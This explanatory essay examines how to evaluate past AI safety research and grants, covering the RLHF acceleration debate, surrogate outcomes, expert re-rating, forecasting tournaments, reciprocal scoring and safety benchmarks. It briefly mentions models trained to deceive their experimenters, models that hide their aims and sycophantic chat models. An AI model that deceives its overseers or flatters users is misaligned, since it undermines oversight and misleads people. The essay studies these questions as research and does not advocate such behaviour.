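Ngo's wider case doesn't depend on the InstructGPT figures. He describes how Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to scale up OpenAI's language models partly because he thought safety research needed stronger ones. Schulman's team justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly as a way to make AI more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. After Irving moved to DeepMind, he started work on the company's first large language model and then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

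Ngo's examples are strongest as evidence about whether others would have done the work. Researchers at each company could say that if they didn't build a chatbot, someone else would, but the people most likely to build one were other researchers who also cared about safety. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recalled that he hadn't expected Sparrow's approach to work and that the team went ahead anyway. That suggests that without its safety researchers, a rich and capable company might have been slow to try RLHF, although Hassabis was speaking after the method had succeeded.

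The replies to Ngo mostly asked what he was comparing the present with. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI on tasks people can't easily check, said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano. Marks was willing to change his career if those choices had made things worse, but he thought Ngo was assuming that the benefits were close to zero. He argued that AI could have turned out worse, with models that were less restrained, reasoned in a form nobody can read, or were useless for research whose results are hard to check. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. He declined to estimate the balance of benefits and harms because he didn't think anyone could do so reliably.

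Another commenter argued that the companies would have built powerful AI even without the safety community, since Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many university researchers would still have been there. The commenter expected that progress would have been slower, but that nobody running the leading companies would have warned the public about extinction. The commenter also doubted that safety researchers would have used the extra time well if they were afraid to work on anything that might improve AI.

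Two more commenters disagreed about what would count as the community failing in its aim to advance alignment faster than capabilities. One thought alignment would have been further along by the time capabilities reached today's level if everyone who cared about safety had refused to work on capabilities. The other replied that this compares the community with a more single-minded version of itself, and that alignment is probably further ahead than it would be if there had been no safety community. The first commenter agreed. The community could therefore have done some good and still have missed an obvious chance to do more.

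The choice of what to take away explains much of the spread in estimates of how far people brought AGI forward:

| Estimate by | What is taken away | AGI arrived sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's post | The whole AI safety community | At most 2–4 years |

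These are all guesses, but only the second and third contradict each other.

Even if people agreed on the size of the acceleration, they could still disagree about whether it did harm. Christiano argues that holding AI back creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that people later exploit all at once. Suppose, using invented dates, that with an early start companies reach nearly dangerous systems in 2030 and dangerous ones 18 months later. With a late start, they reach nearly dangerous systems in 2033, but they have more chips by then and need only six more months to reach dangerous ones. The early start gives researchers three fewer years to prepare, but one more year to study the systems that matter most. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen in that last stage, so he could consider the early start better overall, while someone who thinks the field mainly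 needs years of slow theoretical work would consider it far worse.

Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress down later. He adds that several of them now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly on existing hardware, which he thinks undermines the case for using up hardware early. A commenter replies that this improvement would still be slower if it began when there were fewer chips.

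### Facts, contingency and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that research could establish. Others are about how easily history could have gone differently. Christiano told Habryka that he gives more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random", and that they differ in this way about other technologies too. Still other disagreements are about values, and better facts would not resolve them.

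| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much RLHF improves a chatbot beyond supervised training | Fact | Train the same model both ways with the same budget for human work, and let users compare |
| How much investment ChatGPT caused | Fact | Compare companies' spending plans from just before and just after its release |
| Whether early RLHF helped later safety research | Fact | Trace which later methods were built on it |
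| Whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF | Contingency | Look for groups outside the safety community that were already trying |
| Whether the public would have noticed AI's progress by GPT-4 anyway | Contingency | Study how often a single product has changed the course of other technologies |
| How much risk to accept in order to get AI's benefits sooner | Values | No measurement |
| Whether to put humanity's survival ahead of how good its future will be | Values | No measurement |
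| Whether to judge researchers by their effects or by their conduct | Values | No measurement |

Christiano has already conceded a point on the third row that weakens his defence. He expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, but was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even on GPT-3, so he thinks the best argument against his choice is that safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. This lowers *b* in the formula, because getting a method two years early is worth much less if the next step doesn't work until those two years are over.

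### Judging conduct instead

Ngo thinks people in this position can't be trusted to do this calculation. Someone who wants to justify a project can nearly always find a way the future could go, or the past could have gone, in which it helps. The invented project at the start of this section was worth having if it brought products forward by four months, but harmful if it brought them forward by six. A researcher with a salary, a reputation and friends at an AI company has a strong incentive to believe it was four, and nobody can prove them wrong. Ngo compares such arguments to a promise to invest in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts.

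One commenter used the term "accounting fraud" for a cruder version of the same fault, in which people count the good effects of their work in full but discount the bad ones because somebody else would have caused them anyway. An evaluator can check for this by applying the same assumption about replaceability to the good and bad effects, and asking for a reason wherever an estimate treats them differently. Christiano gives a reason, saying that his team developed RLHF before it was commercially important and that companies would have developed it once it was. That is a legitimate argument for a large *s* and a small *p*, though it depends on whether he is right about the companies.

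Ngo would judge how people behave instead of estimating effects. He wants researchers to choose as if they were also deciding for many others, to state publicly the beliefs behind their decisions, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He also looks for people who have given up money or status, or have criticised the powerful when few others would. Anyone who hasn't shown this kind of integrity should expect others to treat their appeals to unverifiable counterfactuals as rationalisation.

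Asking researchers to state their reasons in advance is useful whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument. If Christiano had written in 2017 how soon he expected other companies to adopt RLHF and which methods it would make possible by 2020, both sides could have checked his predictions.

But people can also choose rules to suit themselves. A researcher who wants to stay at an AI company can decide that integrity means honesty with colleagues, and one who wants to denounce the company can decide that it means speaking out. Even Ngo's rule about deciding for many others can support opposite conclusions. He thinks it would keep people from joining unethical companies. One commenter argued that if everyone worried about AI followed that advice, the people left building it would be those who worried least. Another commenter preferred standard methods from economics for important decisions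 because other people can check the working. People disagree, by contrast, about what the virtues are and how to weigh them.

One advantage of a rule over an estimate is that it is harder to change unnoticed. Someone who has publicly promised never to work on capabilities will find it embarrassing to change the rule when a good job comes up, but they could adjust an estimate a little every year without anyone noticing. The advantage disappears if people pick the rule after picking the job.

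What people did can also be as hard to establish as what would have happened otherwise. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He retracted the claim after commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Motives are even harder to establish. Christiano and a colleague had left OpenAI for a small theoretical research group, and one reader thought this counted against Ngo's account because people who mainly wanted influence would have stayed. Ngo answered that leaving after a few years also fitted his account, because the benefits of staying had shrunk by then, but if both staying and leaving fit the account, neither is much evidence for it.

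Researchers' past behavior may still help a funder decide whom to trust with the next grant. But it doesn't show what their research achieved, since an honest and courageous researcher can spend ten years on a method that never works.

Survivorship bias also affects how people judge conduct. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thinking. The group kept these ideas to itself and continued its theoretical work. According to Kulveit, it got almost no credit for this, and for some time had trouble raising money and keeping staff. He contrasted this with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people admire for how he left OpenAI. Someone who had the foresight never to join could not have earned admiration this way.

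One reader suggested that researchers who hold back a dangerous idea publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. Once others had made the idea public, the researchers could release their original and show that it matched the hash. Another reader had considered doing this but found that writing up an idea well enough to prove it was good took too much work. A third pointed out that having an idea is only a small part of making it succeed, so even a matching hash wouldn't show how much progress the researchers had prevented.

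## Substitutes for the missing outcome

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that research prevented, so people who judge past research usually score something they can observe, such as its citations or what experts now think of it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome they care about. A heart drug trial might track blood pressure because it would take years to see enough heart attacks.

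A surrogate can be badly misleading even if it predicts the outcome well. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and doctors knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly giving a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. *Final report CAST study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

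Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for trusting a surrogate. It has to capture the whole effect of the treatment on the true outcome:

*P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)*

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurements, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change the doctor's estimate of the risk. The heart drugs did not meet this condition, because the patients who took them had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

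Few surrogates meet the condition exactly, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic. An imperfect surrogate can still be useful if researchers know roughly how much it misses, which they can learn from trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. AI safety has no such trials, so an evaluator can only think through the ways a surrogate might fail. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed four of these ways for medicine, and the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints their diagram. The AI examples below are invented.

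| How a surrogate fails | Possible example in AI safety |
|---|---|
| It isn't on the causal path to the outcome | Grants produce many cited papers, but the citations make no system safer |
| The treatment affects only the path that runs through the surrogate, and the outcome has other causes | Models learn to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the danger from models that hide their aims stays the same |
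| The treatment works along a path that the surrogate misses | Researchers persuade a government to delay a dangerous system, and no test score changes |
| The treatment has separate effects of its own | A method makes models more obedient, and also brings more powerful models forward |

A measure can still be good evidence about one factor in the product *T × Y × U × R* (the threat, the research's yield, its use and the share of risk removed), but treating it as evidence about the whole product is a mistake.

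### Asking experts to value old grants

One substitute is to ask well-informed people what old grants turned out to be worth. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Nuño Sempere (2022) tried this with the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, including $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts and $1,145,000 for research at UC Berkeley. He asked six researchers, all friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, to estimate in hindsight the counterfactual value of each grant relative to the others. He didn't ask for the grants' expected value at the time they were made, partly because he expected hindsight bias to distort the answers.

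The researchers first compared pairs of grants in an app, giving answers such as "A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as B", from which the app worked out a value for every grant. They then built a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and each reference grant with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing their two sets of results side by side, they gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among them. (One of the six used only the app, and another read notes of the discussion instead of taking part.)

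Sempere was very surprised to find that a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant often didn't overlap. For example, someone might have valued a grant at 10 to 100 with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other. Two intervals that don't overlap can't both contain the true value, so if each interval misses it 10% of the time, as a 90% interval should, at most 20% of the pairs should fail to overlap. A higher share would mean the researchers were overconfident or were estimating different things with the two methods.

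Sempere thought most intervals were too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. But he hadn't made clear whether he wanted a grant's actual value or its expected value, and people can reasonably give a much narrower range for an expected value. He also averaged the app's results in a way that doesn't work when some estimates are negative. An evaluator who had used only one of the methods would not have noticed these problems.

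After the discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. For one grant, Sempere pointed out that all six researchers' intervals overlapped (between 48 and 54), but overlap is a low standard for agreement. One interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. The researcher who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who answered 48 to 90 was confident it had been very valuable.

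Even close agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers may have converged because the discussion spread useful knowledge, or because they gave in to social pressure. Sempere had also given them all a briefing that contained some of his opinions. If such a group would agree 80% of the time when the evidence pointed clearly to one answer, and 60% of the time when it didn't, agreement would favour the first possibility by a factor of only 1.3. Sempere considers the convergence a weak positive sign, and suggests asking a separate group to make estimates without seeing the first group's. That would reveal the effect of social pressure within the group, but not a mistake that both groups already shared.

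For comparison, Sempere estimated the value of one grant by multiplying the steps through which it might help. The grant went to an Oxford group, GovAI, that studies the politics of AI. He gave a 12% chance that somebody would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the builder. He guessed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good result in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in risk is then

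*0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016*

or 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's own answer was 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50%. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, he got 0.52.

This method has the advantage of being easier to criticise than a relative value. Readers can see, for example, that the answer depends heavily on the rise from 50% to 55%. Sempere based that figure mostly on GovAI's Allan Dafoe becoming head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. The appointment is decent evidence for *U*, because it put someone from the group in a position to apply its ideas. Sempere had to guess *R*, which is how much the ideas would reduce the danger.

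Expert re-rating covers every factor in the product but tests none of them, because the raters never find out whether they were right. It can still reveal inconsistent ratings, and it takes only 20 to 40 hours of work for all nine grants.

### Trusting people who forecast well

Short-run forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes. If the most accurate short-run forecasters also tended to share a view of the long-run danger, a funder might reasonably give more weight to that view and to the research it favours.

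The Forecasting Research Institute was able to look for such a pattern in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Few of them changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

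By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of them show how badly both groups underestimated AI:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
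| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single result, the ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

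Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. The simplest explanation is that experts tend to expect faster progress in their own field, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

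Judged individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A good score on such questions is some evidence that a forecaster knows how the world usually behaves. It is much weaker evidence that they could recognise an unprecedented danger, since the no-change algorithm would also have scored well.

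The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imprecisely. If only a quarter of the variation in the scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15.

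The long-run estimates may be unreliable too. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect among the tournament participants, who were used to thinking about probabilities. But if their answers also depended on the wording, this would hide a real correlation.

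The participants were also unusual. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one reader suggested that those who stayed were especially open to strange ideas, such as extinction from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people may look more for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That would explain why four months of argument changed so little, although the explanation applies equally to the people who weren't worried.

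Even a strong correlation would be evidence mainly about *T*. The resolved questions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI's abilities, which have little to do with whether a safety method works or who will use it. A better test of priorities would have people predict whether a given method will work on next year's models and which companies will use it. Those predictions would at least cover *Y* and *U*.

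The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find short-run questions that matter more to the dispute. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 worked together to find questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their views. Some put the risk at 20% and others at 0.12%. An evaluator could learn much more from forecasts on questions like these, because both sides would have agreed beforehand that the answers mattered.

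### Predicting what other forecasters think

Reciprocal scoring rewards careful forecasts on questions that may never have an answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to aim for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

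Forecasters could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and paying them only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Any of these is stable, because a person who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Anna always works hard, and the other two know that someone in the group does, they can win only by working hard as well. This is why the method needs forecasters with good reputations.

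To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win prizes for forecasts close to the real answers, and the second, the reciprocal scoring group, for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a control group, prizes depended only on luck. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 on the main measure, where lower is better, and both beat the control group's −0.34. On a second measure that also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for real accuracy.

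This is good evidence that people work about as hard under reciprocal scoring, but the set-up was easier than real use would be. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for real accuracy, so anyone trying to predict their forecasts had reason to consider what would actually happen. On AI catastrophe, nobody can pay the panel for being right, so each team would only be trying to predict the other's forecasts.

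In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters each to predict US deaths from COVID-19. In the summer of 2020, each team made one forecast assuming the government changed nothing and another for each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The difference between a policy's forecast and the no-change forecast is its predicted effect. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

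A funder could use the same design to ask how likely an AI catastrophe is with and without a research programme. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring to judge ways of reducing existential risk. Reciprocal scoring is the only one of these substitutes that pays people to think carefully about *R* itself.

The danger is that both teams make the same mistake. Let *θ* be the true answer, *b* an error that both teams share, and *e₁* and *e₂* the errors that belong to each team alone. Their forecasts are then *θ + b + e₁* and *θ + b + e₂*, and the difference between them is

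*(θ + b + e₁) − (θ + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂*

The shared error cancels out, so it does not affect the score. If both teams believe a research direction will cut the risk by two percentage points, but it actually does nothing, everyone earns a perfect score. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that each person's information is unbiased, which sets *b* to zero.

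The COVID-19 forecasts show how large a shared error can be. The median forecaster expected 280,000 American deaths in 2020, and there were nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 death toll was within the range the forecasters considered plausible, close to their 75th percentile. The median forecast's error for that year was also more than twice the effect they expected from the best combination of policies, a little over 40,000 deaths.

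The forecasters could still have ranked the policies correctly, since a policy that beats another at 280,000 deaths probably also does so at 379,000. Later studies of real measures support parts of the ranking, such as the low place it gave a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found weak evidence for the forecasters' top choice among single policies, a three-week stay-at-home order. Karger and colleagues point out that the order they described was stricter than most American ones. Similarly, two teams might misjudge the danger from AI and still correctly rank the methods for reducing it, as long as they have the right threat model.

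Someone with good private information can also lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But companies hold much of the relevant evidence on AI, and an outsider's chance of finding a confidential test result may be close to zero, so an employee who knew the result would do best to forecast as if they didn't. In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

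In the existential risk tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, so they scored badly at predicting others. This is a simpler explanation for the pattern than the risk being low. Their scores show that they misjudged the other participants, who might themselves have been wrong about AI.

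### Citations, adoption and benchmarks

Most evaluations of research rely on more ordinary signs of success, such as citations. Citations are some evidence for *Y*, because researchers often cite work they have built on, but they also cite work because it is fashionable or to criticise it. An evaluator can get better evidence by counting the later projects that used a method and would have had to do something else without it. Even a high count shows only that the method was useful to researchers. A low count proves little if the work is recent, since some important papers go almost unnoticed for decades.

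Adoption by AI companies is good evidence for *Y* and *U*, but it may be no evidence about *R*, as with RLHF. If a company would adopt a profitable method 90% of the time whether or not it reduced the risk of catastrophe, adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1 for *R*.

Adoption is more informative when a method has a drawback for the company, such as slower models. If a company would adopt such a method 30% of the time when its own tests showed less risk, and 5% of the time when they didn't, adoption would favour a real benefit by 6 to 1, provided the tests were reliable. The 5% would be too low if the company also adopted such methods to impress the public or a regulator.

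Gains on safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) seem closer to the outcome, since they measure how systems behave. But Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked a model's general capability. They gave a set of language models 12 tests of general ability and gave each model a single capabilities score, using the combination of test scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then measured how the capabilities score correlated with each safety benchmark, adjusting every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

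| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
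| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks to make it help with harmful tasks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

By comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Several safety benchmarks were therefore more closely related to capability than capability tests usually are to each other. Researchers have used one benchmark, QuALITY, to study how people could oversee AI, while the tournament's organisers counted the same benchmark as a measure of AI progress.

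A rising score on one of these benchmarks is poor evidence that safety research worked, because the score would have risen anyway as companies trained larger models. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring how far a model's score exceeds what its capability predicts. If a model scores 60 on TruthfulQA, and equally capable models trained without the safety method usually score 57, the evaluator can credit the method with only 3 points, not the whole improvement since 2021.

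Adjusting for capability can also give a safety method too little credit. This happens when every company adopts a method that makes its models both more truthful and more capable, because no models without the method remain for comparison. The cleanest test is to train the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can agree to hold the model constant in this way, but found that such agreements tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is the easiest way to raise the score.

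Their results also depend on the models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral. They suspect that some older robustness tests measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but came to track capability later. They therefore recommend that developers recheck the correlations whenever training methods change, and that new safety benchmarks report them from the start.

Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine-learning safety research, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. MT-Bench's correlation of 0.79 shows that the benchmark is a poor surrogate for alignment, not whether alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that if alignment has dangerous exceptions that persist as models improve, current benchmarks don't capture them.

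The table also shows that the choice of benchmark can determine the conclusion. As models became more capable, they looked safer on TruthfulQA and more dangerous on WMDP. DeMets warns in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may track one clinical outcome but not others. A benchmark can likewise be useful for one threat model and irrelevant to another, so evaluators need to choose the threat model before the benchmark.

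Some researchers instead point to failures they predicted that later appeared in models. This is evidence about *T*, and its strength depends on how surprising the failure would have been to someone with a different threat model. If people who expected a catastrophe gave a failure a 90% chance of appearing, and sceptics gave it 60%, seeing it favours the first group's view by only 1.5 to 1. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the failure came about. If experimenters deliberately trained a model to deceive them, they showed that a model can be deceptive, but not that ordinary training makes models deceptive.

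A predicted failure can also appear for a reason other than the predicted one. Suppose a researcher warned in 2018 that training models on people's approval would make them tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models did this more often, which seems to support the prediction, but they found almost the same trend in base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Training on approval may still make models more sycophantic overall, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that more capable models are worse. A funder who responded to the warning by paying only for better human feedback would then have addressed only part of the problem.

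## Standards for scores that can guide funding

All these substitutes can mislead, but funders still have to choose among research directions, and they may soon have much more money to spend. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

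Large funders seem to explain their new AI safety grants in public more often than they grade their old ones. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, published its reasons for five grants made in the first half of 2026. It argued that regulators had the authority to test advanced models but not the means to test for the right risks, and that the institutions meant to use the tests could be dismantled. It is too early to grade these grants, but in 2028 anyone could check whether regulators had used the tests. Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter named its biggest wins, a sample selected for success. Its technical AI safety team also investigates grants and writes up its findings. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers junior grantmakers a share in this work. If the team keeps and releases these write-ups, readers could later see what it expected.

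None of this amounts to a score. A score that could guide the next grants needs a procedure that evaluators can't adjust after seeing the results.

### The procedure

The evaluator should fix the list of judgments before looking at how any of them turned out. This limits survivorship bias, because nobody can drop a case after learning that it failed. A mechanical rule works best, such as the $10,000 threshold that Sempere used for Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, could supply similar lists for other funders and years. Cases can also disappear by accident. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* counts nine grants but lists only eight. The missing one seems to be a grant to the researchers Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, whom Sempere mentions later.

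The list should include the options that people rejected. Otherwise an evaluator can't distinguish a funder who chooses well from one who simply receives good applications. Only the funder can supply rejected applications, but published work sometimes shows what a researcher left out. Critch scored ten areas where people were already working and publishing, so a promising area with no researchers couldn't appear in his table. His report with Krueger, published six months earlier, covered 29 research directions, according to CHAI.

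Next, the evaluator copies each claim in the author's own words, with its date and caveats. This protects against faulty memory and reading a vague old sentence as a precise forecast. If the author explained the claim later, the evaluator records the explanation on a separate line with its own date.

The evaluator then names the threat model behind the claim, so that nobody marks a judgment wrong just because people now worry about something else. In a comment on Critch's post, Paul Christiano suspected that most of its unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large various risks were. If so, an evaluator who scores Critch's rankings without naming his threat model is mostly scoring his estimates of risk.

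Before looking for answers, an evaluator should write down how to check the parts of a judgment that can be checked. This limits the temptation to count whatever happened as a hit. The evaluator should also announce the rule for combining the answers, because different rules can give different results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of their own scenario of rapid AI progress. They found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. That figure combines categories of predictions, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They gave reasons for preferring the categories, but an evaluator who announces the rule in advance doesn't have to persuade anyone that the result didn't influence the choice. Grades should also be dated, as forecasts are, because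 new data can change them. By July, more data had raised Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure from about 65% to about 75%.

At least some evaluators should work without knowing the outcome, which limits hindsight bias and outcome bias. They need a briefing that contains only facts. Sempere included opinions in his, and some participants complained. He later thought it might have been better to hold back the opinions until people had made their own judgments.

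Evaluators who do know the outcome can then estimate counterfactual impact as a range, which limits false precision and can go below zero. They should state whether they are imagining the absence of a researcher, a grant or a whole field, so that they don't compare estimates that answer different questions.

A second group should repeat the work without seeing the first group's answers or briefing. This limits the effect of social pressure, but it catches a shared mistake only if the two groups differ in something relevant, such as their threat models or where they have worked.

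Finally, the evaluator publishes the full spread of answers, including the blanks. If half the evaluators give a grant 0 and half give it 10, the average is 5, a score none of them gave. Sempere's researchers disagreed about whether some grants could have done harm, and a funder would want to know that before making a similar grant.

### A sheet for interpretability

Critch's 2020 score for interpretability shows how much of such a sheet one can fill in today. The sheet should include later opinions, but they differ widely. Interpretability was among the directions that most excited the specialists McLean interviewed, whereas *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticizes most of the arguments for how it would reduce risk.

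In the table, "open" marks something that somebody could still find out, and a blank marks something that nobody can know.

| Entry | Critch on interpretability |
|---|---|
| Date | 19 November 2020 |
| Claim | Work on interpretability "contributes to existential safety in a fairly direct way on the margin today" |
| Score | 8 out of 10 for helpfulness |
| Options scored with it | Nine other areas, with scores from 1 to 8 |
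| Options left out | Areas in which nobody was yet working |
| Threat model | Harm from interactions among many AI systems and institutions |
| First route to impact | Developers misjudge their own systems less |
| Second route | People can hold systems and their designers to account, perhaps before any harm occurs |
| Third route | Rival institutions and countries can see enough of each other's AI to cooperate and sign treaties |
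| Forecast that neglect will fall from 6 to 2 | Open until 2030 |
| Forecast that companies will need interpretability to develop products | Open until 2030 |
| Probability of catastrophe without the research (*T*) | Critch gave no figure |
| Usable results (*Y*) | Open |
| Use by developers and governments (*U*) | Open |
| Share of the risk removed (*R*) | |
| Difference from a world without the research | |
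| Score from evaluators who don't know the outcome | Open |
| Score from a second group | Open |
| Later opinions | Enthusiasm among McLean's interviewees; strong criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* |

The threat model comes from the post. In a later reply to Christiano, Critch wrote that he assigned the largest share of his probability of catastrophe to problems other than a single system's misalignment with its users or creators. He also wrote about reducing existential risk to "tolerable levels", such as below 3% or 1%. This suggests he thought the risk was higher, but it isn't a figure for *T*.

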